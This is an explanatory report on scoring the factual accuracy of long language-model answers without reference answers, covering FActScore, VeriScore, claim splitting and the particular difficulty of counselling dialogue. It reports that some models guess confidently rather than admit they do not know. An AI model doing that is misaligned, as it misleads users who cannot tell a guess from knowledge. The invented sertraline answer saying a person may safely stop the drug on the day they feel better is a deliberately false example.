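# Scoring the factual accuracy of long AI answers without a reference answer, and why it is hard in counselling dialogue

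## What is measured, and what "reference-free" means

Factuality scoring measures how much of a text is true. For long answers from large language models, a common procedure is to split the answer into short statements, check each one against a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and report the share of statements that the source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built the best-known version, *FActScore*, and tested it on short biographies. Other researchers have since adapted the procedure to medicine. It is much harder to apply to conversations in which a distressed person looks to a chatbot for support.

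Here is an invented answer to a question about sertraline, a common antidepressant:

> Sertraline is an antidepressant of the SSRI class. It usually takes a few weeks to lift a person's mood, and it is safe to stop on the day you feel better.

Most of this is right, but the last part is wrong and could hurt someone. Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety, so doctors normally lower the dose in steps. A grader who has to mark the whole answer true or false must mark it false. The grader would also have to mark false an answer that described sertraline as a sleeping pill that works within the hour and is safe to stop at any time. A single true-or-false mark doesn't show that the second answer is worse.

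Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with two generated biographies. In one, 66.7% of the statements are supported, and in the other, 10.0%, but an all-or-nothing rule gives both a zero. Grading each sentence does not solve the problem, because sentences from the ChatGPT of early 2023 contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. Some researchers had added a "partly supported" label for such sentences, but Min and colleagues object that graders disagree over what counts as "partly".

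### Claims, precision and recall

A *claim* is a short statement that gives one piece of information and can be true or false. Min and colleagues call it an atomic fact. The sertraline answer contains four claims: that sertraline is an antidepressant, that it is an SSRI, that it usually takes a few weeks to work, and that a person can safely stop taking it the day they feel better.

The *knowledge source* is the body of text used to check the claims, such as Wikipedia, a set of web search results or a collection of medical articles. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing false answers, defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source backs it beyond debate. Every other claim is unsupported, including any that no passage mentions.

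*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the knowledge source supports. If the source is a good drug reference, the sertraline answer scores three out of four, or 75%. The harmful claim counts the same as the harmless ones.

Precision defined this way depends on the source as well as on the answer. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that claims should be checked against a source that the system's users trust, because sources conflict and nobody has access to a single list of all true statements. So a true claim can count as an error. For example, one system wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. He may well have done so, but his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, so the claim counted as unsupported.

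An answer can also get a perfect score by saying very little. "Sertraline is an antidepressant" has a factual precision of 100%. *Factual recall* is meant to catch this by measuring the share of the information an answer should contain that it does contain. Min and colleagues measure only precision, and they warn of this problem with a short biography of Mary I of England. Its statements are accurate and cover her parents, her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's reign, but it doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

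An *omission* is a gap of this kind in which the reply leaves out information it needed to be safe or adequate. If the sertraline answer had ended after its third claim, its precision would have risen to 100%, but a reader about to throw away the tablets would still have had no warning.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to decide what the answer should have contained. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a shortcut from earlier work. They fix a number K of supported claims that a full answer ought to reach, divide the supported claims in the actual answer by K, and cap the result at 1. They then combine precision and recall into *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, which lies between 0 and 1 and sits closer to the lower of them:

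F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 6, the sertraline answer has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 3/6 = 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6. In the paper's experiments, K is the median number of claims per answer. Recall here depends only on the number of true claims, so six trivial ones about sertraline would earn full recall even if none was a warning. The shortcut therefore penalises short answers but does not detect specific omissions.

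In this report, *hallucination* means a statement that is false or has no support in the available evidence. Studies use the term quite differently, so their hallucination rates are often not comparable. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. In FActScore's automatic version, the judge receives a claim, usually with some passages from the knowledge source, followed by the question "True or False?" The judge can be wrong, so its verdicts need checking too.

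### Comparison with a reference answer

Before these methods, the standard way to grade generated text automatically was to compare it with a *reference answer*, a reply written or approved by a person. The two classic measures count shared words. IBM researchers published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, compares only single words, and people often report it as an F1 of word precision and recall.

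Neither involves any check on truth. Suppose the reference answer is "You should not stop taking sertraline suddenly", and two systems reply as follows.

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-1 (F1) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should stop taking sertraline suddenly. | No | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Come off sertraline gradually, with your doctor's help. | Yes | 0.13 | 0 |

The dangerous reply contains six of the seven words in the reference and lacks only "not". The correct reply shares only the drug's name with the reference, so it has no matching two-word sequence and its BLEU score is zero. This example is extreme. BLEU was meant to be averaged over a whole set of translations, where accidents like this partly cancel out, and a second or third reference answer would help a little. But there are many good ways to tell someone not to stop a medicine abruptly, and no list of reference answers will include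 them all. This problem gets worse as replies become longer and freer.

### Three things called a "reference"

FActScore avoids the problem because it is *reference-free*, in the sense that it uses no reference answer. Min and colleagues asked each system for a biography of a named person, and nobody wrote a reference biography to compare it with. Two accurate biographies can both score 100% even if they have hardly a sentence in common.

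FActScore still needs a knowledge source, which some authors also call a reference. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes checking claims against a "reference knowledge source". FActScore can therefore be correctly described both as reference-free and as checking claims against a reference.

The score depends heavily on the knowledge source. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims without any passages to read, it estimated the factual precision of biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, at 82.1%. Human checkers with access to Wikipedia had put it at 42.5%. When ChatGPT received Wikipedia passages along with each claim, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

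Some methods need no knowledge source. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) draws several answers to the same question from the same model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Papers on such methods sometimes reserve the term "reference-free" for them, which excludes FActScore. These methods can miss a mistake that the model repeats in every answer, because the answers will be consistent.

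"Reference" also appears in the term *reference annotations*, which are labels from people who have checked the same claims by hand. Researchers need them to find out whether an automatic scorer works. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to label the claims in biographies from three systems, then compared the automatic scores with the human ones. For each system, the best variant of the scorer came within two percentage points of the human score. Anyone can now run the scorer on a new biography without paying for labels, but the evidence that its scores are accurate comes from the freelancers' labels, which cover only biographies checked against Wikipedia.

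The labels are not perfect either. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported, all from a system with web search, and judged that 10% were mislabelled. One mislabelled claim was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirmed this on the newspaper's page but not on his.

FActScore is "reference-free" in the sense that it needs no reference answers. A team that wants to use it on a new kind of text still has to find a knowledge source that covers the subject before it can produce any score, and has to pay for a set of reference annotations before it has good reason to trust the score. Wikipedia and annotations from a few freelancers were enough for biographies, but reference answers, knowledge sources and reference annotations are all scarce for counselling replies.

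### Why accuracy matters in emotional support

An *emotional-support conversation* is a dialogue in which a supporter, human or machine, helps a distressed person feel understood and cope. Much of what a good supporter says is neither true nor false. "That sounds exhausting" makes no claim to check, and a suggestion to ring a friend tonight can be unwise but not inaccurate. But supporters also make factual claims, such as how long a medicine takes to work, whether panic attacks are dangerous, or what number to call in a crisis, and these can be wrong even when the reply is kind and its tone is well judged.

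Early research on these systems focused on tone. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 34 studies that had appeared by December 2023. Sixteen were about chatbots, and their aim was empathetic replies that fit the context, which is a different goal from accuracy. The review lists the lack of effective evaluation methods among the field's main unsolved problems.

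Many people now use general chatbots in this way. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though the survey cannot show which led to which. The headline figures also don't separate advice about a breakup from advice about homework. Company and advice probably overlap a good deal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on a survey from May of that year, describes uses that include company in lonely moments, talk about feelings, and advice on relationships and life choices.

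The models behind these chatbots can answer far more factual questions correctly than those that Min and colleagues tested in 2023, but some still guess readily when they can't. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 55% (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The rate measures how readily a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly, not how much of its writing is false, so a model can answer a great many questions correctly and still have a high rate.

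These results come from factual questions on a broad range of topics, so they don't measure error rates in support conversations. They do show that a strong model may give an answer when "I don't know" would be correct. Someone who asks whether it is safe to skip tonight's tablet can't easily tell whether the reply is one of those answers.

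## How FActScore scores a long answer

FActScore is the factual precision of each answer, averaged over many answers. Min and colleagues define it in two steps. Let y be an answer, A(y) the list of claims in it, and C the knowledge source. The score of that one answer is

f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y))

The score of a language model M on a set of prompts is then

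FActScore(M) = mean of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

The mean gives every answer the same weight, however long it is. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 claims, all of them supported, and another with 50 claims, 10 of them supported. The model's FActScore is the mean of 100% and 20%, which is 60%, although only 20 of its 60 claims are supported.

FActScore averages only over the prompts that the model answers. Counting a refusal as zero would give "I don't know" the same score as a page of made-up claims. But leaving refusals out lets a model raise its score by declining questions it would have got wrong, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

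### The assumptions, and why the test uses biographies

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the texts in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they meet these conditions fairly well. A biography consists mostly of specific, objective statements about dates, jobs and places. Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. Biographies also let the researchers vary their subjects' nationality, profession and fame.

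Two annotators agreed on about 91% of claims. About 70% of their disagreements arose because the claim was debatable, not because an annotator was careless. For example, they disagreed about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", and he patented a metal detector in 1931, but Alexander Graham Bell had built one in 1881. Another claim was debatable because Wikipedia gives two different years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See.

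Wikipedia's coverage was also fairly good. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the whole web for evidence. Three were true, including the claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir.

The equal weighting is less well justified. A wrong film credit lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong cause of death, and the choice of biographies gives no reason for this. The convention keeps the arithmetic simple and probably does little harm in biographies, unlike in the sertraline answer.

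The formula also scores each claim separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a generated biography of Dick Hanley that combines facts about two men of that name, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer. The biography describes a person who never existed, but it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

Min and colleagues say that FActScore is unsuitable for facts that are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, and for sources whose texts often conflict. They also doubt that it suits human writing that deceives on purpose or by implication. Song, Kim and Iyyer, who introduced the later scoring method *VeriScore*, add that FActScore assumes every claim is verifiable, which makes it a poor fit for most kinds of writing. Much of an emotional-support conversation therefore falls outside its scope.

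The original paper includes only one small test beyond biographies, in which ChatGPT summarised ten papers on language processing and an archive of the field's papers served as the knowledge source. The researchers' own labels gave a score of 66.2%, and the automatic version gave 73.6%. They call this a proof of concept and ask others to test more subjects at scale.

### The human study of 2023

The researchers drew 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted candidates into 20 groups by fame and region and sampled evenly from each, so obscure people probably make up a larger share of the test than of ordinary users' questions. They then gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT were OpenAI models without search, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine.

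InstructGPT first split each answer into claims, and annotators corrected the result, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test then labelled the claims. They marked a claim "irrelevant" if it clearly had nothing to do with the prompt. Otherwise they searched English Wikipedia and marked it "supported" or "unsupported". The work was slow, mostly because an answer held 26 to 41 claims on average.

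The paper's example from a biography of Ylona Garcia shows how the labels work. One sentence says that she has appeared in various television shows and names three of them. It breaks down into eight claims, which the table rewords slightly.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in a number of television shows | Supported |
| One show she was in is *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters ASAP mean "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
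| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Unsupported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Unsupported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

The irrelevant claims are about programmes that matter here only if Garcia was in them, which Wikipedia doesn't confirm. Four of the eight claims are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. Without the irrelevant claims, it would score four out of six, or 67%. A human reader might say that the sentence names three shows and gets one right. *ASAP* accounts for three claims and the other shows for two each, because the sentence also spells out what *ASAP* stands for.

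The full results are below. The four label rows give average percentages across all 183 prompts, including those a system declined to answer.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported | 42.3 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| Unsupported | 43.2 | 27.5 | 11.1 |
| Irrelevant | 14.0 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| No answer | 0.5 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
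| Annotator agreement | 96 | 90 | 88 |

ChatGPT's score can be calculated from its column. It answered 85.8% of the prompts, and 50.0 / 85.8 = 58.3%. The denominator includes irrelevant claims, so they lower the score just as unsupported ones do. This affects PerplexityAI most, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving out the irrelevant claims raises its score from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%, which widens the gap between them from 13 points to about 21.

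All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. PerplexityAI's precision also fell, by half, even though it uses search. Claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that models open with facts that appear often in their training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

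PerplexityAI could have scored close to 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues rechecked a sample of 30 of its unsupported claims and found that 43% could each be contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. For example, the system said Eric Hacker was named pitcher of the year, when he was named pitcher of the week. Annotators rejected another 23% only after reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned the fact if it were true. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so sentences with citations were no more likely to be supported.

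These scores are for systems from early 2023. OpenAI has since reported hallucination rates on FActScore of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3, both with web browsing. ChatGPT was tested without browsing in 2023, so the difference doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

### The automatic estimator

Labelling by hand costs $4 an answer, and few teams could afford that for every new model, so Min and colleagues (2023) built an automatic version. On the package's page, they estimate that it costs about $1 per 100 sentences to run. Their released code works as follows.

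1. Ordinary software cuts the answer into sentences.
2. InstructGPT receives each sentence with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". Eight worked examples come first. Seven are always the same, and the code picks the eighth for its resemblance to the sentence.
3. For each claim, a search program picks the five most relevant passages from the person's own Wikipedia page, in a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023.
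4. An LLM judge receives the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?"
5. The code calculates the share of claims that the judge accepted.

The judge is either ChatGPT or LLaMA 7B, a small open model that was further trained to follow instructions. With LLaMA, the code compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word. ChatGPT did not provide probabilities, so the code searches its reply for the two words. If both occur, the later one counts. If neither occurs, as can happen in a rambling reply, the code marks the claim as supported unless the reply contains "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information".

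Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing answers, but this worked less well. For the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question became "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" The model answered "Vice President", which was also true, but the method rejected the claim because the answers differed.

LLaMA often marked claims as true because they sounded plausible. It accepted the false claim that Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. To catch such mistakes, the researchers added a second check called *nonparametric probability*, or NP.

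NP hides one word of the claim at a time and uses a fill-in-the-blank model to estimate that word's probability from passages on the person's page. A word that appears nowhere in the passages gets a probability of zero. The code averages the probabilities, ignoring very common words, and accepts the claim if the average is above 0.3. In the combined version, a claim counts as supported only if both the judge and NP accept it, so adding NP can lower a score but never raise it.

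The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label. In the Garcia example, a judge that accepted "*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show" and its companion claim would score the sentence six out of eight, or 75%, compared with 50% from the annotators' labels. Newer evidence suggests that crediting irrelevant claims can inflate scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five methods meant to make them more accurate and scored them with VeriScore, which also credits true but irrelevant claims. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

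### Does the estimator err by less than 2%?

The original paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2% for the estimator, but this is true only of the best version for each system. The error is the gap between the automatic score and the human score for a whole system. The table compares the four versions that use passages, with a coin flip as a baseline. Each cell shows the error in percentage points, then an F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which is high only if the judge rejects most of the claims that annotators rejected and few others.

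| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA + NP | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |
| ChatGPT + NP | 5.2 / 86.6 | 4.7 / 77.8 | 8.7 / 60.8 |
| Coin flip | 7.5 / 52.2 | 8.3 / 45.0 | 21.5 / 25.7 |

The smallest errors in the three columns are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.1 points, but no version has an error under 2 points in all three. LLaMA with NP is off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT's biographies and by 9.9 on PerplexityAI's. Someone scoring a new model has no human score for checking which version to trust, so the realistic error is several points and may be close to ten.

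The swing occurs because NP lowered both estimates when only ChatGPT's was too high. LLaMA alone marked far too many of ChatGPT's claims as supported and estimated its score at 75.4%. NP brought that down to 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. But NP also lowered the estimate for PerplexityAI, which was already right at 71.6%, to 61.6%. LLaMA with NP therefore puts PerplexityAI 3 points ahead of ChatGPT, compared with 13 points in the human scores.

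The error in the overall score can also be small when many individual verdicts are wrong. If 60 of 100 claims are supported, a judge that rejects 15 supported claims and accepts 15 unsupported ones still reports the correct score of 60%, despite making 30 mistakes. A judge whose only mistakes are accepting five unsupported claims reports 65%, and looks worse because its score is further from the true one.

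In the study, LLaMA alone was only 0.1 points off the human score on PerplexityAI, but its F1 there was just 51.1. If a judge rejects about as many claims as the annotators did, an F1 of 51 means about half of its rejections are wrong and it misses about half of the unsupported claims. Adding NP raised the F1 slightly but made the overall score much worse. ChatGPT was the best judge of single claims in every column, yet LLaMA with NP came closer to the human score on two of the three systems. A coin flip was also only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT, because the true score happened to be near 50%.

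Errors that cancel out may be acceptable to someone comparing two chatbots over hundreds of answers. But someone who wants to catch a false statement about a medicine before a user reads it needs the verdict on that particular claim to be right, so F1 is the better guide.

Min and colleagues also looked at 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave as the judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. For example, to reject a claim that an actor was in a film, a checker may have to read the actor's whole page and see that the film isn't listed. In another 17%, the judge would have been right with only the relevant passage, but got the claim wrong because of the other passages.

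Newer judge models also make errors that vary between the systems being scored, so a fixed correction would not repair the scores. *OpenFActScore* repeated the test on the same human labels with four open models. Google's Gemma had the smallest total error but was 6.3 points off on InstructGPT and 4.2 on PerplexityAI. Llama 3.1 came within 3 points on the two OpenAI systems but was 9.0 off on PerplexityAI. None of the four kept its error under 2 points on all three systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of several automatic factuality metrics, also found that the metrics' errors vary from system to system.

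The estimator is better at ranking models. Min and colleagues ran their two recommended versions, ChatGPT as the judge and LLaMA with NP, on biographies of 500 more people, and the two sets of model scores had a correlation of 0.99. The scores themselves still differed widely. GPT-4 got 73.1% from one version and 59.9% from the other, and OpenFActScore later gave the same biographies 50.1%. The two versions also disagreed on the order at the top, with GPT-4 beating ChatGPT by 1.5 points in one and losing by 0.5 in the other. A FActScore of 73% is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judge, and even then a gap of one or two points between models means little.

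### The penalty for short answers

As the sertraline example showed, a shorter answer can have higher precision. A biography that stops after the person's nationality and profession also leaves out the later claims, which are the least accurate.

However, a shorter answer scores better only if the claims it keeps are more likely to be correct than the ones it drops. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a model trained to prefer the shortest of several answers. It made very few claims and still had poor FActScore precision.

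The released package includes a penalty that the original definition lacks. Release notes in the software database of Safety CLI describe it as an addition similar to the one in BLEU. If n is the number of claims in an answer and γ (gamma) is a threshold, the code multiplies the answer's precision by

exp(1 − γ/n) if n ≤ γ, and by 1 if n > γ

The default threshold is 10 claims, or roughly two sentences of biography. An answer with ten claims keeps its full score, one with eight keeps 78%, one with five keeps 37%, and one with a single claim keeps about 0.01%. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) prints the exponent as (1 − γ)/n instead. That version would cut a ten-claim answer to 41% of its score, so anyone reimplementing the penalty should follow the code.

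The package applies the penalty by default and reports the score with and without it. Setting gamma to 0 turns the penalty off. Min and colleagues expect that the penalty won't change how systems rank unless one of them consistently writes very short answers.

With the default setting, the penalty can give short advice a higher score with a harmful claim than without it. The sertraline answer in the previous section has four claims and a precision of 75%. The penalty multiplies this by 0.22, which gives 17%. Removing the dangerous claim that it is safe to stop on the day you feel better raises precision to 100%, but with three claims the multiplier falls to 0.10, so the final score drops to 10%.

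The penalty also doesn't account for whether the extra claims are useful. *Core* (2024) warns that a model can raise its precision by adding obvious facts or repeating itself, and this padding also gets an answer past ten claims. Later scores replace the penalty with measures of recall, which have their own problems.

Answers with no claims need a separate rule. The released code drops them, as it does refusals, whereas Amatya and colleagues count them as zero in their precision figures. If a test set has many purely comforting replies, that choice alone could change the average substantially.

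The package's refusal detector, which is off by default, is also a bad match for counselling. Its general-purpose setting treats any answer that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A reply that opened with "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then gave wrong advice about a medicine would therefore be excluded from the score. The documentation recommends that users write a detector for their own model, and a team scoring support conversations would need to do so.

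## Splitting an answer into claims

The way a scorer splits an answer into claims can change the score substantially. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, made five lists of claims from the same set of generated biographies. They checked every list with the same judge and the same Wikipedia pages, and the average score ranged from 33.0% to 47.7%.

Suppose a chatbot is explaining what altitude does to boiling water and writes:

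> It boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest, because the air pressure there is lower, and tea made up there is terrible.

FActScore's splitter turns everything in a sentence into claims and does not replace pronouns, so it might produce the list below. This split and the later ones were made by hand using each method's rules, and the real software may word the claims differently.

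1. It boils at 100 °C.
2. It boils at 100 °C at sea level.
3. It boils at about 70 °C.
4. It boils at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest.
5. Mount Everest is a mountain.
6. The air pressure on top of Mount Everest is lower.
7. Tea made on top of Mount Everest is terrible.

The sentence contains no factual error, but a judge would probably reject the third claim, which no longer includes the location, and the seventh, which is an opinion. The sentence would then score five out of seven, or 71%. The list also leaves out the claim that the lower pressure causes the lower boiling point, and that claim could have been wrong.

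### How small a claim should be

The main argument for splitting is that a judge can miss an error in a long claim. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a method for dividing compound claims, explains that if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts a third, the support can outweigh the contradiction and lead the judge to accept the whole claim. If the chatbot had written 40 °C for Everest, a judge might still have accepted the sentence because the rest of it is right.

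However, splitting has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that California and New York have banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, but a splitter could go on to extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". The paper therefore doesn't include smallness in its criteria for a good claim.

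Splitting an answer too finely also distorts its score. Song and colleagues found a list with four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If it were an ordinary Napoleonic museum, the last two claims would be false, but the list would still score 50% because the first two would be true.

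Evidence is mixed on whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and inconsistent changes for specialised fact-checking models, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to reason about side issues.

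*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 6 points when each piece came with its own evidence, but had almost no effect when every piece came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered F1 by almost 7 points. So splitting is most likely to help if the scorer searches separately for each claim, as FActScore and VeriScore do. But these experiments mostly concern single claims. A long answer needs some splitting anyway, because a scorer can't report a share of claims without it.

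### How much context a claim needs

*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, nobody can check "It boils at 100 °C" without knowing what "it" is. Wanner and colleagues tested the effect of this rewriting with a method called DnD, which produces a bare and a rewritten version of each claim in one step. The bare claims scored 35.9% and the rewritten ones 47.7%. About 16% of all verdicts changed from false to true, and in almost half of those cases rewriting had replaced a pronoun.

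Vague claims can also pass when they shouldn't. The judge accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected "Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for the newspaper of Wesleyan University".

Adding context can introduce new errors. One true claim was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The rewriting model added another wrestler's name as an alias, and the judge then rejected the whole claim. DnDScore avoids this by showing the judge both the short claim and the version with context, and asking it to check only the short one. For the third boiling claim, the judge would see "It boils at about 70 °C" with the full Everest version beside it.

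Scores under DnDScore were higher, averaging 51.6% for the DnD claims and 61.5% when the software rewrote whole sentences before splitting them. Rewriting first can repeat the same background fact in sentence after sentence, which inflates the score. Wanner and colleagues didn't compare any of these averages with human labels, so the higher ones aren't necessarily more accurate.

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) define a *molecular fact* as a claim with just enough context to identify exactly whom or what it is about. For Ann Jansson, "the Swedish footballer" is enough to distinguish her from others of that name. Adding her birth date and club could lead a judge to reject a true claim for lack of evidence, because few pages about her mention both. Some claims, such as "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level", need no added context.

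Their software uses a language model to decide whether a name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would settle it, such as a profession or birth year, then adds that detail to the claim. On 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, the judge gave the right verdict for 68.7% of bare claims and 74.7% of molecular ones. A plain instruction to add context did slightly better, at 76.2%, but a hand check of 25 claims found that it had added too much to 56%, compared with 24% for the molecular method. With every method, the judge was poor at catching errors. It recognised only 38.8% of unsupported claims in molecular form and 22.4% in bare form.

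Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing for missing context by checking whether restoring it would change the verdict. In their example, a podcast about electric cars features a John Smith who supports government regulations. Without that setting, a checker might find that he opposes regulation of something else and call the claim false. "Water boils at about 70 °C" also fails the test, because adding that the water is on Everest makes it true.

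### Lost conditions and missing facts

"On top of Mount Everest" is a condition, so replacing pronouns and clarifying names would not restore it. Lost conditions may be the more common fault. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 451 claims extracted by SAFE, a scorer that checks claims with web searches. About 13% were incomplete. Of those, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained something ambiguous and 6% made a comparison with one side missing. In the paper's main example, an answer says that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim leaves out the condition.

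Their method, VeriFact, repairs the list after extraction. Three language models check it for incomplete claims and for missing links of time or cause. If any of them flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one. For the boiling sentence, VeriFact should put Everest back into the third claim and add that water boils at a lower temperature there *because* the pressure is lower. The three models flag many problems that don't exist, but the researchers accept this because rewriting a sound claim should leave it sound.

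For the main test, annotators worked through 1,168 claims, completing some and adding others. The researchers chose answers where incomplete and missing claims were frequent, so the rates are higher than in ordinary text. GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 41.7% to 70.4% for four other methods. This comparison favours VeriFact, because GPT-4o is also one of the three models it uses to find faults, and had the same instructions in both roles. But a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still did well, with 26.3% of its claims judged incomplete.

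When the annotators completed claims by hand, 24.9% of the corrected claims got a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the original claims had made the answers look too accurate. Wanner and colleagues found the opposite when they restored context in biographies. Missing context can therefore raise or lower a score, so no fixed correction will remove the error.

Liu and colleagues also measure omissions, using lists of *reference facts* that a good answer should contain. Their benchmark has 1,096 questions. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, they come from four language models' answers, with unsupported claims removed. Recall is the share of the listed facts that an answer covers. One model, asked why English was not the official language of the United States, replied only that the country had no official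 language at federal level. Its answer scored 100% for precision but 33.7% for recall.

Unlike a fixed target number of claims, this method can show which facts are missing. But recall depends on who supplied the list. GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% on the questions whose lists came partly from its own answers and 16.5% on the Reddit questions. The lists also come from reference answers written by people or machines, so a score that includes this recall is not fully reference-free.

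### Whether to filter out opinions and advice

VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. The extracting model works on one sentence at a time, but it also sees up to three sentences before it, up to one after it and any question that the text answers. It resolves pronouns from this context and skips opinions, advice and fiction. From the boiling sentence, it should extract two claims:

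- Water boils at 100 °C at sea level.
- Water boils at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest because the air pressure there is lower.

The remark about tea is gone, and precision is 100%.

Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. This is limited evidence for VeriScore, because the annotators were asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and SAFE ran without its final relevance check. VeriScore found about 2 claims per sentence in biographies, 0.9 in answers to everyday chatbot prompts and 0.03 in fiction, which is roughly what a reader would expect. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version with the same definition of a claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure.

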